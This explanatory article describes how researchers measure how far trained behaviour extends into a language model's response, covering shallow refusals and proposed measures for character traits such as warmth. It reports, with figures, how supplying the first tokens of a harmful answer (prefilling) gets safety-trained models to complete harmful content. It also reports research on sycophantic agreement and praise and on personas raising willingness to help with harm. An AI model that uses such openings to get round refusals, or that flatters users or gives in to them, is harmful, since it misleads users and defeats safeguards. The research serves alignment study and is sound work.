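# Measuring how far into a response a trained character trait extends

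## How token depth is measured for refusals

Token depth is how far into a language model's response an effect of training extends, counted in tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Safety researchers measure it for refusals. A model that declines a harmful request usually does so in its first few words, which causes several of its known weaknesses. Developers also train models to have character traits, such as warmth, candor or curiosity, and this training too may shape the whole response or only its opening. Because of how the methods for refusals work, they can't be applied to these traits unchanged.

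### Tokens, prefixes and reference models

A language model writes a response one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the response so far, and the software draws one token and adds it to the text. The first k tokens of a response are its prefix of length k. A researcher can also write the prefix and let the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Since the model works from the text alone, it continues from a supplied prefix much as it would from one it had produced itself.

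To build an assistant, developers first pre-train a base model on a very large body of text. The base model can continue any text plausibly but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Developers then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights on a smaller, chosen set of material. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce example answers, and preference training teaches it to make the better of two answers more probable. Safety training uses these methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and character training uses them to teach it a manner of responding. Both work by changing the probabilities of the next token.

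Measuring what a round of training changed requires a reference model, which is the same model before that round. Refusal studies usually use the base model. For a character trait, the reference would be the model just before character training, which may already refuse harmful requests and answer politely.

### Divergence at each position

The two standard measures come from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two base models of that period, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the safety-trained ("aligned") chat versions of each. Their requests were the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI, a benchmark that spans eleven kinds of misuse. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without its safeguards supplied a harmful answer to every instruction. The researchers then ran the aligned and the base model over these fixed answers and,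 at each position t, compared the two distributions for the next token:

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y before t) ‖ π_base(· | x, y before t))

Here x is the instruction, "y before t" is the part of the answer that precedes position t, and π is a model's distribution over the vocabulary. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability under the first model and its probability under the second, with each token weighted by its probability under the first. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the first model favours tokens to which the second assigns little probability.

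In a constructed example, the vocabulary has two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". At the first position, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208, or about 1.15. Later in the answer, the aligned model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model 0.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is 0.02. Putting the base model first in the formula changes the divergence at the first position to 1.36, because each direction weights the differences by the probabilities of the model named first, as *Features as Rewards* (2026) notes for the same formula.

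Qi and colleagues found that, in both model families, divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They called this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training had changed the model's predictions mainly at the start of the response. They measured divergence on harmful answers that the aligned models would almost never have written themselves, so the curve shows how training changed predictions on text the models rarely produce. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this kind of average, which at position k includes only responses at least k tokens long. Later points on a curve may therefore be based on fewer texts, and different ones, than earlier points.

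### Supplied openings

A divergence shows that predictions differ, but not whether the difference would stop a harmful answer. To test this, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a response, let the model finish it, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

The aligned Llama-2 model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then put such phrases at the start of answers from the base models, which had received no safety training. Without a supplied opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. With one, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. It was 14.4% with "I apologize" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.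 A few words had this large an effect because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply, a pattern the models had already learned in pre-training.

For the second measure, the researchers reversed the experiment by giving the aligned model the first k tokens of a harmful answer, then plotted the rate of harmful completions against k. They also trained refusals deeper into the response by fine-tuning the Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples that each contained a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at once; otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

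| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful completions, original chat model | Harmful completions, after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the loss occurs within five tokens, and the curve is almost flat after twenty. Even at forty tokens, 43% of the original model's completions did not count as harmful, so most of the protection was "a few tokens deep", but there was no sharp cutoff. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in newer models, whose refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10% after a 25-token harmful opening.

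After the deeper training, the divergence on later tokens also rose, so the two measures agreed. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case that explains why they should. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and changes nothing else. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it also falls to zero, and the model looks safe in ordinary use. But if someone supplies the first token, the model continues the answer just as it would have before the training.

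### Later curves

Qi and colleagues measured their curves on Llama-2 and Gemma, models released in 2023 and early 2024. The same basic shape appears in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, for which *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The later work also shows that the shape depends on the training method and the form of the response.

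In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three open models, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi families, whose built-in safeguards had been removed. They used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, presented either in random order (standard direct preference optimisation, or DPO) or in three stages from easy pairs to hard ones. Their measure, which is simpler than KL divergence, is the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response under the untrained model minus its log-probability under the trained model. A positive value means that training has suppressed the token. Over 200 unsafe responses, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. If the logarithms are natural, standard training made a typical unsafe token at these positions about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about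 8,000 times less likely.

Those numbers are large for positions where shallow training should have had little effect. One possible reason is that preference training directly lowers the probability of rejected responses, and Kumar and colleagues measured suppression on held-out responses of the same kind. Total suppression roughly tripled in all three model families, but when the researchers supplied a harmful opening, the rate of harmful completions fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3 and only from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama 3. A deeper curve went with better resistance in each family, but it didn't predict the size of the improvement.

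Divergence follows other patterns in reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before they answer. Sun and colleagues rewarded such models for assessing a request's intent in their reasoning, and divergence stayed high throughout their responses to safety prompts but low on general ones. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to assess the request, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The divergence between the model before and after that training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the word that states the decision, and fades during the reply. The peak is where the response commits to complying or refusing, which in an ordinary refusal is the first few tokens. Researchers have also plotted divergence by position after training for aims other than refusal, such as mathematical reasoning in *Sparse but Critical* (2026).

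### Why late positions learn so little

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers do not naturally write refusals that start halfway through a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it would have to recover from.

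*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why the training signal is small late in a refusal. Models tend to continue whatever course the text has already taken, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has begun, the base model therefore predicts the rest of it with some confidence, and training has little to correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on the correct token's score is proportional to the probability still missing from it. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a word in the middle 0.9, the pushes are 0.95 and 0.1. The paper proves, under stated conditions, that the training signal at late positions stays small over many steps, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

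The proof assumes that late tokens have probabilities close to 1. In the measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities climb steeply after the first positions but level off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues consider that high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would work, and treat the data as support for a weaker version of the assumption. This seems fair, but it means the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

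Bach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because all later tokens depend on them, while a late token contributes only its own term. They measure unfinished learning by counting the tokens that the base model still rates as more probable than the aligned model does. Most of these are punctuation, formatting and common words. Reading a divergence curve as a measure of safety can therefore be misleading, because the curve also reflects changes in layout and phrasing.

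### What a refusal has and a warm answer lacks

Three properties of refusals make these measurements possible. The first is that the outcome is nearly binary, so a judge can count refusals. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* describes safety alignment as an implicit choice between two classes, fulfil or refuse. Some replies fall in between, such as one that steers a harmful request towards something safe, and judges disagree about individual responses. Still, Kumar and colleagues found that their judge model matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses.

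Refusals also have stock opening words, so a researcher knows which words to supply and which positions to check. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) lists ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B token by token, with "sorry" at position 3 and the start of "cannot", "can't" or "don't" at position 7. Whether a model will refuse is also usually settled early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sampled several endings from the same partial train of thought in four reasoning models. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the endings rarely differed in whether the model refused.

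The stock words that open a response don't always show whether the model is committed to refusing. In *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two reasoning models open most responses to harmful requests with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. Ri and colleagues could predict the final outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, but the token itself was almost no help. A strong preference for one first token may also have little effect on what follows. On school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B puts nearly all its probability on a single first token, yet in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), forcing a different one barely changed how often it got the answer right.

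Recognising a harmful request is separate from committing to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a small experiment with a medical model, covering 14 requests that the model went on to refuse. While the model was still reading, signs of concern appeared for 11 of these requests and refusal language for only 5. Once it began to answer, refusal language appeared for all 14.

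Consider a constructed example for a trait such as warmth, in which someone has failed a driving test twice and asks how to prepare for the third. A cold answer might be: "Start with the examiner's report, which lists every fault. Book two lessons on those faults. Choose a slot outside rush hour." A warm answer might be: "Start with the examiner's report, which lists every fault. Two lessons on just those should do it, because you clearly have the rest. A second fail stings, and plenty of good drivers have one. Choose a slot outside rush hour and give yourself an easy morning."

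Both answers begin with the same sentence of about a dozen tokens, so a stock opening can't distinguish them. A sympathetic first phrase wouldn't distinguish them either, since a curt answer can also begin with "Sorry to hear that". The shared sentence doesn't commit the response to either tone. Both continuations are natural after it, and the warm answer could still turn brisk halfway through. The outcome also changes gradually. Removing the remark about good drivers makes the answer a little less warm, and removing the part about the easy morning makes it less warm again, but neither change flips it from one class to another.

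Both refusal measures can still be applied to such text. The divergence between a warmth-trained model and its reference can be computed at every token of either answer, but a high value might reflect warmth, longer sentences or a different use of commas. One can also supply the first two sentences of the cold answer and let the trained model finish. For refusals, one would then count the harmful completions, but here someone has to score how warm each completion is.

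## Deciding what depth should mean for a trait

A refusal usually comes early and decides the whole response, so researchers can discuss its depth with little risk of confusion. For warmth, "depth" could mean how long the warm phrases last, how early one could predict a warm answer, or whether the model would become warm again after a cold start. A model's warmth can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another, so researchers have to choose which one to measure before collecting data.

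All the candidate definitions of depth start from a trait score, a number for how strongly a piece of text shows the trait. The scorer can be a person, a classifier or a judge model, which is a language model that scores text against a written rubric. The examples below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

### Five quantities

Write s(·) for the trait score of a text and E for an average over prompts and sampled responses, and cut each response into segments of equal length, such as 50 tokens. Local expression is the average score of the segment at position t, read by itself:

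e(t) = E[s(segment t)]

It shows where in the response the trait appears. The cumulative score is the average score of everything up to token k, and shows how much of the trait a reader has seen by then:

C(k) = E[s(first k tokens)]

The forecast score concerns text that does not exist yet. A researcher fixes one prefix, lets the model finish it many times, and averages the scores of the complete responses:

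V(k) = E[s(whole response) | first k tokens]

This shows how much the opening has already determined the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) resamples completions in this way at each token to see where a model's final answer changes. The curve of harmful completions that Qi and colleagues plotted is also a forecast score, but it measures harm instead of a trait and uses openings that the researchers supplied.

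Measuring carry-over and recovery also requires the reference model. One model writes the first k tokens, the other writes the rest, and the judge scores only the rest. T is the average score of that later text when the trained model writes the whole response, and R is the average when the reference model does. TR is the average when the trained model writes the first k tokens and the reference model continues, and RT is the average with the roles reversed.

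carry-over(k) = (TR − R) / (T − R)

recovery(k) = (RT − R) / (T − R)

Carry-over is the share of the trait that remains after the reference model takes over, so it shows whether the opening alone can sustain the trait. Recovery is the share that returns when the trained model continues an opening that lacks the trait. Both scores exclude the first k tokens, because a very warm opening would otherwise raise carry-over even if nothing warm followed.

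For refusals, carry-over can be very high. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama-2 base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the gap in harmful answers between it and the aligned model shrank by 97%. With "I apologize" alone, the gap shrank by 79%. These figures only approximate carry-over, because the researchers chose the phrases instead of taking each opening from the aligned model. Still, they show that carry-over can be high even when training is shallow. Qi and colleagues use "deep" to describe a model that can return to safety after a harmful start, which is called recovery here.

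### Two models with the same average

Suppose models A and B each write 200-token responses, and the score of a prefix is the average of its segments' scores. A real judge's score for a prefix may not exactly match that average.

| Tokens | A, local | A, cumulative | B, local | B, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 51–100 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 101–150 | 20 | 46.7 | 40 | 40 |
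| 151–200 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A judge who read only complete responses would find the models equally warm. B's local expression is twice A's from token 101 onwards, but A's cumulative score stays higher until the last segment. After three segments, A's cumulative score is still 46.7, although its local expression has fallen to 20, because the first 50 tokens make up a third of the average.

The gap matters most when someone wants a single depth in tokens, which requires a cutoff. Suppose the reference model scores 10 throughout, and depth is the last position at which the trained model keeps at least half of its initial lead. A starts 70 points ahead, so the cutoff is a lead of 35. Its local lead drops to 30 in the second segment, which gives a depth of 50 tokens. Its cumulative lead is still 36.7 at token 150, so the same rule applied to the same responses gives a depth of 150 tokens.

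Exchanging openings with the reference model after 50 tokens could separate A and B again. Without the exchange, A averages 26.7 over the remaining text and B averages 40. If the reference model reaches 20 when it continues A's effusive opening and 16 when it continues B's milder one, carry-over is 60% for A and 20% for B. If A reaches 15 and B reaches 37 after a neutral opening from the reference model, recovery is 30% for A and 90% for B. On these numbers, A's trait persists mainly because its opening is strong enough that almost any model would follow it up, while B shows the trait however the response began.

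The two shares are sensitive to small errors when training has had little effect on the later text. A's lead in the later text is only 16.7 points, so an error of 5 points in one hybrid average would move its carry-over or recovery by 30 percentage points.

### When the outcome is settled

The forecast score depends on how responses differ from one another, so it can't be worked out from the table. If every response from A follows the same pattern, the forecast is 40 before the first token and stays there. If half of B's responses score 60 in every segment and the other half score 20, the forecast starts at 40, moves to 60 or 20 after the first segment, and then stays the same. If each of B's segments instead scores 60 or 20 at random, regardless of earlier segments, the forecast moves by 5 points with each segment, and the outcome is uncertain until the last segment. B's local expression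 is 40 throughout in both cases.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out the mathematics for harm. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper's "conditional expected harm" is V(k) with a harm score in place of the trait score. Its average over all the openings a model writes for itself is the same at every k, so a plot of the mean forecast against position is flat for every model and can't be used to measure depth. The spread of the forecasts does change with position. Young defines the information at a position as the average squared change in the forecast when that token appears, and proves that these amounts sum to the variance of the final score. The "harm horizon" is the position after which no information remains. When B's responses come in two kinds, the variance is 400, all of it in the first segment. If its segments vary independently, each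 contributes 25 to a total variance of 100.

Young then proves that training to reduce expected harm gives no direct signal to positions past the horizon. The proof requires only that the finished text have a score between 0 and 1, so it also applies to a warmth score rescaled to that range. If every segment of a response can still change that score, the horizon lies at the end of the response and training can reach all of it. Diffuse traits such as warmth might therefore not be as shallow as refusals, but this is an inference from the theory, and it fails if the opening sets the tone of the rest.

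The same paper gives a reason to define depth by scores instead of by divergence. All positions in a response share the model's weights, so training that acts on early tokens also shifts predictions at late ones. Past the horizon, that shift is not correlated with harm. But Young offers no rule for combining prompts. A trait might settle within 5 tokens on one prompt and remain unsettled for 200 on another, and the average would not describe either prompt.

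### Where different traits can appear

No quantity suits every trait, because traits differ in where they have a chance to show.

| How the trait appears | Example | Suitable quantity |
|---|---|---|
| At the opening | A friendly greeting | Carry-over |
| Spread evenly | An informal register | Local expression |
| When something calls for it | Candour about a flaw | Cumulative score, then recovery |
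| Tied to an answer | Agreeing with a false claim | Forecast score |

A greeting belongs at the start, so its absence from the third paragraph doesn't indicate weak training. A more useful test for a greeting is carry-over, which is whether it changes the text after it. Register, the level of formality in someone's language, can show in any sentence, so its local expression should stay roughly level if the training reached the whole response. *Back in Style* (2026), which covers simulated users, makes a similar division in its written profiles. The profile of an anxious customer gives hedging and politeness as rates, both "high", and separately lists the events that set the customer off, such as a vague answer or being rushed.

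A model can show candour only when it has something unwelcome to say. If ten replies to a flawed business plan each contain one candid sentence, in a different one of ten segments each time, local expression averages 10% in every segment, as if all the replies were slightly candid throughout. It is more informative to measure the share of replies that have named the flaw by each point, a cumulative score that here climbs from 10% to 100%. A test of recovery would add an opening that praises the plan and check whether the model still names the flaw.

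For such traits, the choice of prompts can affect the score more than the choice of model. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) had a model label each sentence of a response for praise and its strength, then added up the strengths and subtracted the amount of praise the user's contribution deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 1.3% of those on economics questions. That gap is twice the one between the most and least flattering of the four models tested, which praised excessively in 32.3% and 12.0% of responses overall. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%. Because the score is a sum, a second half with little praise cannot lower it, though it would lower an average.

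A few tokens settle whether a response agrees with a false claim, as with a refusal, but those tokens can come anywhere in the response. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, count a response as sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's false claim despite knowing the right answer. If the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, the number the model gives determines whether it has agreed. Praise comes before or around that number, and the paper finds that sycophantic agreement and praise have separate representations inside the model. The forecast score for agreement could therefore hold steady through a flattering opening and then jump at the answer.

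A warm tone is similarly poor evidence that a model will give in. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores warmth and giving in separately, so a reply can acknowledge a user's frustration and still reject the user's accusation against a colleague. Under one of its rules, a reply fails if it opens by approving a draft and buries the serious objection among minor edits. Scoring only the opening of such a reply would miss the objection, while scoring the whole reply might miss that the objection came too late.

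Warmth falls into several rows of the table. The instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) cover contractions and a relaxed style, which fit any sentence, but also reassurance "when users face challenges". Some parts of warmth also tend to appear at particular points in a response. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had people mark each supportive tactic in replies to 101 Reddit posts. In about nine out of ten replies from each of three language models, they found a run of paraphrase and validation followed by advice, information or more paraphrase. They found the same pattern in 61% of replies by human writers.

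A drop in warmth after the first paragraph may come from the custom of putting sympathy before advice, which the reference model probably follows too. A fair comparison measures warmth in both models at the same position in the response, on the same prompts.

### Tokens and turns

In a conversation, depth can also be measured over turns. Suppose a model opens every reply warmly but turns flat after 100 tokens, even in the fiftieth reply. Its warmth is shallow within each reply but has not faded over turns. Another model might be warm throughout its first reply but flat from the tenth reply on. Averaging over all the text in a conversation would obscure the difference between these patterns.

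Most work on whether a persona lasts looks at turns of conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models and found that the models gradually reverted from their assigned personas to their default behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models often drift from their usual persona when users are emotionally vulnerable or ask them to reflect on their own processes, and concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" them to it. Pulipaka and colleagues test whether each model holds its position over five replies. In one of the tests in *Open Character Training*, by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), the original model writes the whole first reply and the trained model has to return to character in the second. They call this a prefill attack, but it measures recovery across turns, so its result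 can't give a depth in tokens.

### Depth as resistance to pressure

Some researchers use "depth" for how well a trait or belief survives attempts to dislodge it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured "belief depth" after implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. A deep belief, in their sense, affects related tasks, withstands challenge and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations. Beliefs given in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them in a four-turn debate. Training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that mostly held, unless they were blatantly false. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text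 that stated it.

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to personas. The tool runs 30 test items on a model, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. Five measures feed a score for identity adoption, which is whether the model speaks as the persona and keeps doing so when someone asks it to stop. Six others feed a score for value drift, which is mostly whether the model becomes more willing to help with harm or gives less aligned answers. The rest of the items don't count towards either score. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The scores for GPT-4.1 as the villain Voldemort were as follows.

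| Source of the persona | Identity adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, so it was worth separating identity from values. Another persona, a mystical voice called Spiral, scored 0.81 on identity in GPT-4o but still refused all 40 harmful requests. Value drift has a narrow meaning here, though. A persona based on Marie Curie scored near zero on it because the persona was benign, and a model successfully trained to be warm would presumably score near zero too.

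Surprisingly, a two-sentence system prompt matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every identity measure. Much of its effect on values came from an explicit instruction to answer in character. With only "You are Lord Voldemort", identity adoption was 0.85 but value drift fell to 0.18. Leading questions in a pressure test can also easily produce the depth the test is meant to measure. When the researchers replaced them with open questions, one item for the tag-dependent persona fell from 0.80 to 0.00, and an item on whether Voldemort justifies its claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. These were single items, and the scores in the table already use the open wording.

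A reader commenting on the post objected that Maiya and colleagues found trained characters much harder to dislodge than prompted ones, and asked whether model size explains the disagreement. Maiya and colleagues trained only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a larger model may follow a system prompt more faithfully. But size probably doesn't explain all of it, since Slocum and colleagues saw prompted beliefs collapse in a 70-billion-parameter model. The kind of fine-tuning may matter as much. Maiya and colleagues trained on preference pairs and then on 12,000 transcripts in which the model reflects on or acts out its character, while *Personascope* describes its own fine-tuning as narrow. *Personascope* also compared prompting with fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely took on the prompted personas, scoring 0.35 for Voldemort against 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B.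 The *Personascope* result is best read as a warning that a prompt can sometimes match a weak fine-tune, and it doesn't refute the advantage of full character training.

The pressure usage is practical because developers want to know whether users can talk a model out of its character, and token depth doesn't measure that. A system prompt might make every sentence of a reply sound like Voldemort, which would earn a perfect score for local expression, but one contrary instruction might make the model drop the character. Pressure tests can also reveal whether a model has a second character to switch to. In a follow-up with the same tool, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, telling the Chinese model GLM that it was Claude brought out a distinct style, while telling Kimi the same thing had no effect.

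Token depth can be counted, and it shows where in a reply the trait appears, which matters to someone deciding what to train on. A model might open with a kind sentence under any amount of pressure and write the rest coldly. It could pass a pressure test that gave each reply a single score, but measuring local expression would reveal the coldness. Researchers who need both measures can call the pressure result "robustness" and keep "depth" for positions in the text. Recovery belongs partly to each, since an opening that lacks the trait is a mild form of pressure, and its length can be counted in tokens.

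## Scoring the trait on longer and longer openings

Plots of the cumulative score and the forecast score look alike because both show a trait score against k, but the cumulative score measures the trait in the opening itself, while the forecast score measures it in the complete responses that follow from that opening. An opening of brisk instructions that usually leads to an encouraging ending has a low cumulative score and a high forecast score at the same token.

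### Cutting finished responses

To plot a cumulative curve, a researcher samples complete responses from the trained model, say ten for each of 50 prompts. The researcher then cuts copies of each response to the first 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and a judge scores each copy without seeing the rest of the response. The average score at each length is one point on the curve. Repeating these steps with the reference model gives a second curve for comparison.

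A cut at exactly 50 tokens will often split a sentence, and judges may react to the break itself. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) isolates the part of a reply in which a model agrees or disagrees with a user. It instructs a language model to remove words only from the end of the reply and to stop at the end of a sentence or at a semicolon. For a cumulative curve, the researcher can end each opening at the last complete sentence before the cut and record its length in tokens. The curve then can't start before the end of the first sentence, which matters little for a diffuse trait.

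Every cumulative curve ends at the score of the whole response, so the score of an opening has to agree more closely with that final score as the opening grows. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports this pattern for a reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people will prefer. Across 50 prompts, the correlation between the score of the text so far and the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. Overlap alone could produce most of this rise, though the paper takes it as evidence that partial scores predict final ones. Suppose a response has n blocks with independent scores of equal variance, and the final score is their average. The average of the first m blocks then has a correlation of √(m/n) with the final score. For three blocks, the correlations are 0.58, 0.82 and 1, even though no block influences the next.

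### Completing the same opening many times

A forecast curve can use openings from the same sampled responses as a cumulative curve, but it needs more compute because the trained model has to finish each opening many times and the judge has to score every result. With 50 prompts, ten openings per prompt at each of five lengths, and ten completions per opening, the judge has to score 25,000 responses. A cumulative curve with the same prompts and lengths needs 2,500 scores, and the model generates only 500 responses.

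It would take less compute to show a scorer the opening and treat its score as the forecast, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows that this is risky. Given two complete responses to the same prompt, ordinary reward models of seven sizes and types picked the one people preferred 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each, they did so 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Extra training to predict the final score from every token raised the best result at the halfway point to 88.9%. Nikulkov also points out that such a prediction doesn't measure the quality of the opening itself, and that it depends on which model writes the continuation.

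These near-chance results seem to conflict with *InCo-DPO* (2025), which reports a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's scores for the first 100 tokens and for the whole response. One likely reason is that the correlation covers responses to many instructions, some of which lead to higher scores whatever the model writes. Nikulkov's test compares two responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't help predict which one scores higher. Some of the *InCo-DPO* responses were also shorter than 100 tokens, so the opening was the whole response and the two scores were identical.

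The difference between the two curves closely parallels a result from research on reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they made it answer immediately 100 times and let it finish reasoning 100 times. Sentences that carried out a calculation changed the forced answers most. When the model could finish, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. Forcing an answer understates the influence of a plan because the model has not yet done the calculations that follow from it.

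Cumulative trait scores have the same limitation. An opening such as "There are two things to cover, the form itself and how you're feeling about it" contains little warmth but makes a warm passage later very likely, which only the forecast score would reflect.

### Where the outcome changes

Bigelow and colleagues developed the forecast procedure for questions with a definite answer, using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model first writes one response, called the base path, by taking the most probable token at every step. At each position in the base path, the researchers list every token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, up to a limit of ten. They substitute each of these tokens at that position and sample 30 continuations from each. A second model then extracts the final answers from the responses. The outcome distribution for that position is the share of each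 answer, weighted by the probability of the text that led to it.

To find abrupt changes, the researchers reduce each distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the first token. A statistical model then fits straight lines to the resulting curve, with breaks where the data support them. They count a response as having an abrupt change when the evidence for at least one break is more than nine times as strong as the evidence for none.

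In one example, the question depended on identifying an actress born on a certain date. Until token 34, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Abrupt changes were common in some of the seven tasks, which had about 30 questions each, and almost absent in others.

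| Task | Responses with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that need several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| School mathematics | 27% |
| Writing a short story | 7% |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 0% |

A low figure can have different causes. On the coin task, the model was nearly certain of its answer before the first token, so the answer had little room to change. The story task is the closest to a diffuse trait, but its prompt offered two possible endings, and the outcome was which one the model used. A gradual drift from one ending to the other would not count as an abrupt change. The break detector also gave false positives on nearly flat curves, because the software rescales each curve and magnifies small fluctuations. Bigelow and colleagues had to tune the detector by hand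 and add a little noise.

Some of the changes came at unexpected tokens, such as an opening bracket in a mathematics problem. A token's probability was a poor predictor of whether it would change the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that looking instead for positions where the model is unsure of the next token picks out choices without consequences, such as "company" against "company's". Resampling avoids this error because both words lead to the same answers.

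Each base path took about a million tokens, which cost $2 at the time, and the whole experiment cost about $500. Using 10 to 20 continuations instead of 30 gave very similar numbers of changes. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, later studied how far the cost can be reduced. They sampled 200 continuations at each position for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for a few, on two models with 8 billion parameters. With that many samples, the curves were smooth except at a few sharp forks, so most of the jaggedness in smaller experiments is sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations.

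Because neighbouring positions have nearly the same forecast, averaging over them can replace some of the sampling. With resampling at every fourth token, smoothing five continuations per position was as accurate as using 25 without smoothing. At the largest forks, though, smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Wide spacing between resampled positions also blurs forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.07 to 0.16 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as the spacing grew from 4 tokens to 16. *Forking Fast* covers only multiple-choice answers, and it is still unknown whether forecasts of an open-ended quality such as warmth are as smooth.

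For a graded trait, the forecast at each position is an average score, and the number of completions limits how small a change a researcher can detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 30 completions has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 5.2 points. A jump of 5 points between neighbouring positions could therefore easily be chance. With 200 completions at each position, the standard error of the difference falls to 2 points.

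### How much of the final score an opening explains

One base path is a poor summary of a model that samples its responses. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of getting through a base path without sampling some other token that would greatly change the outcome. The average for each task was between 13% and 33%. To describe the model's usual behaviour, it is better to sample many openings for each prompt and ask how much of the variation in final scores they account for. For a single prompt, the quantity is

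share(k) = variance of V(k) across openings / variance of the final score

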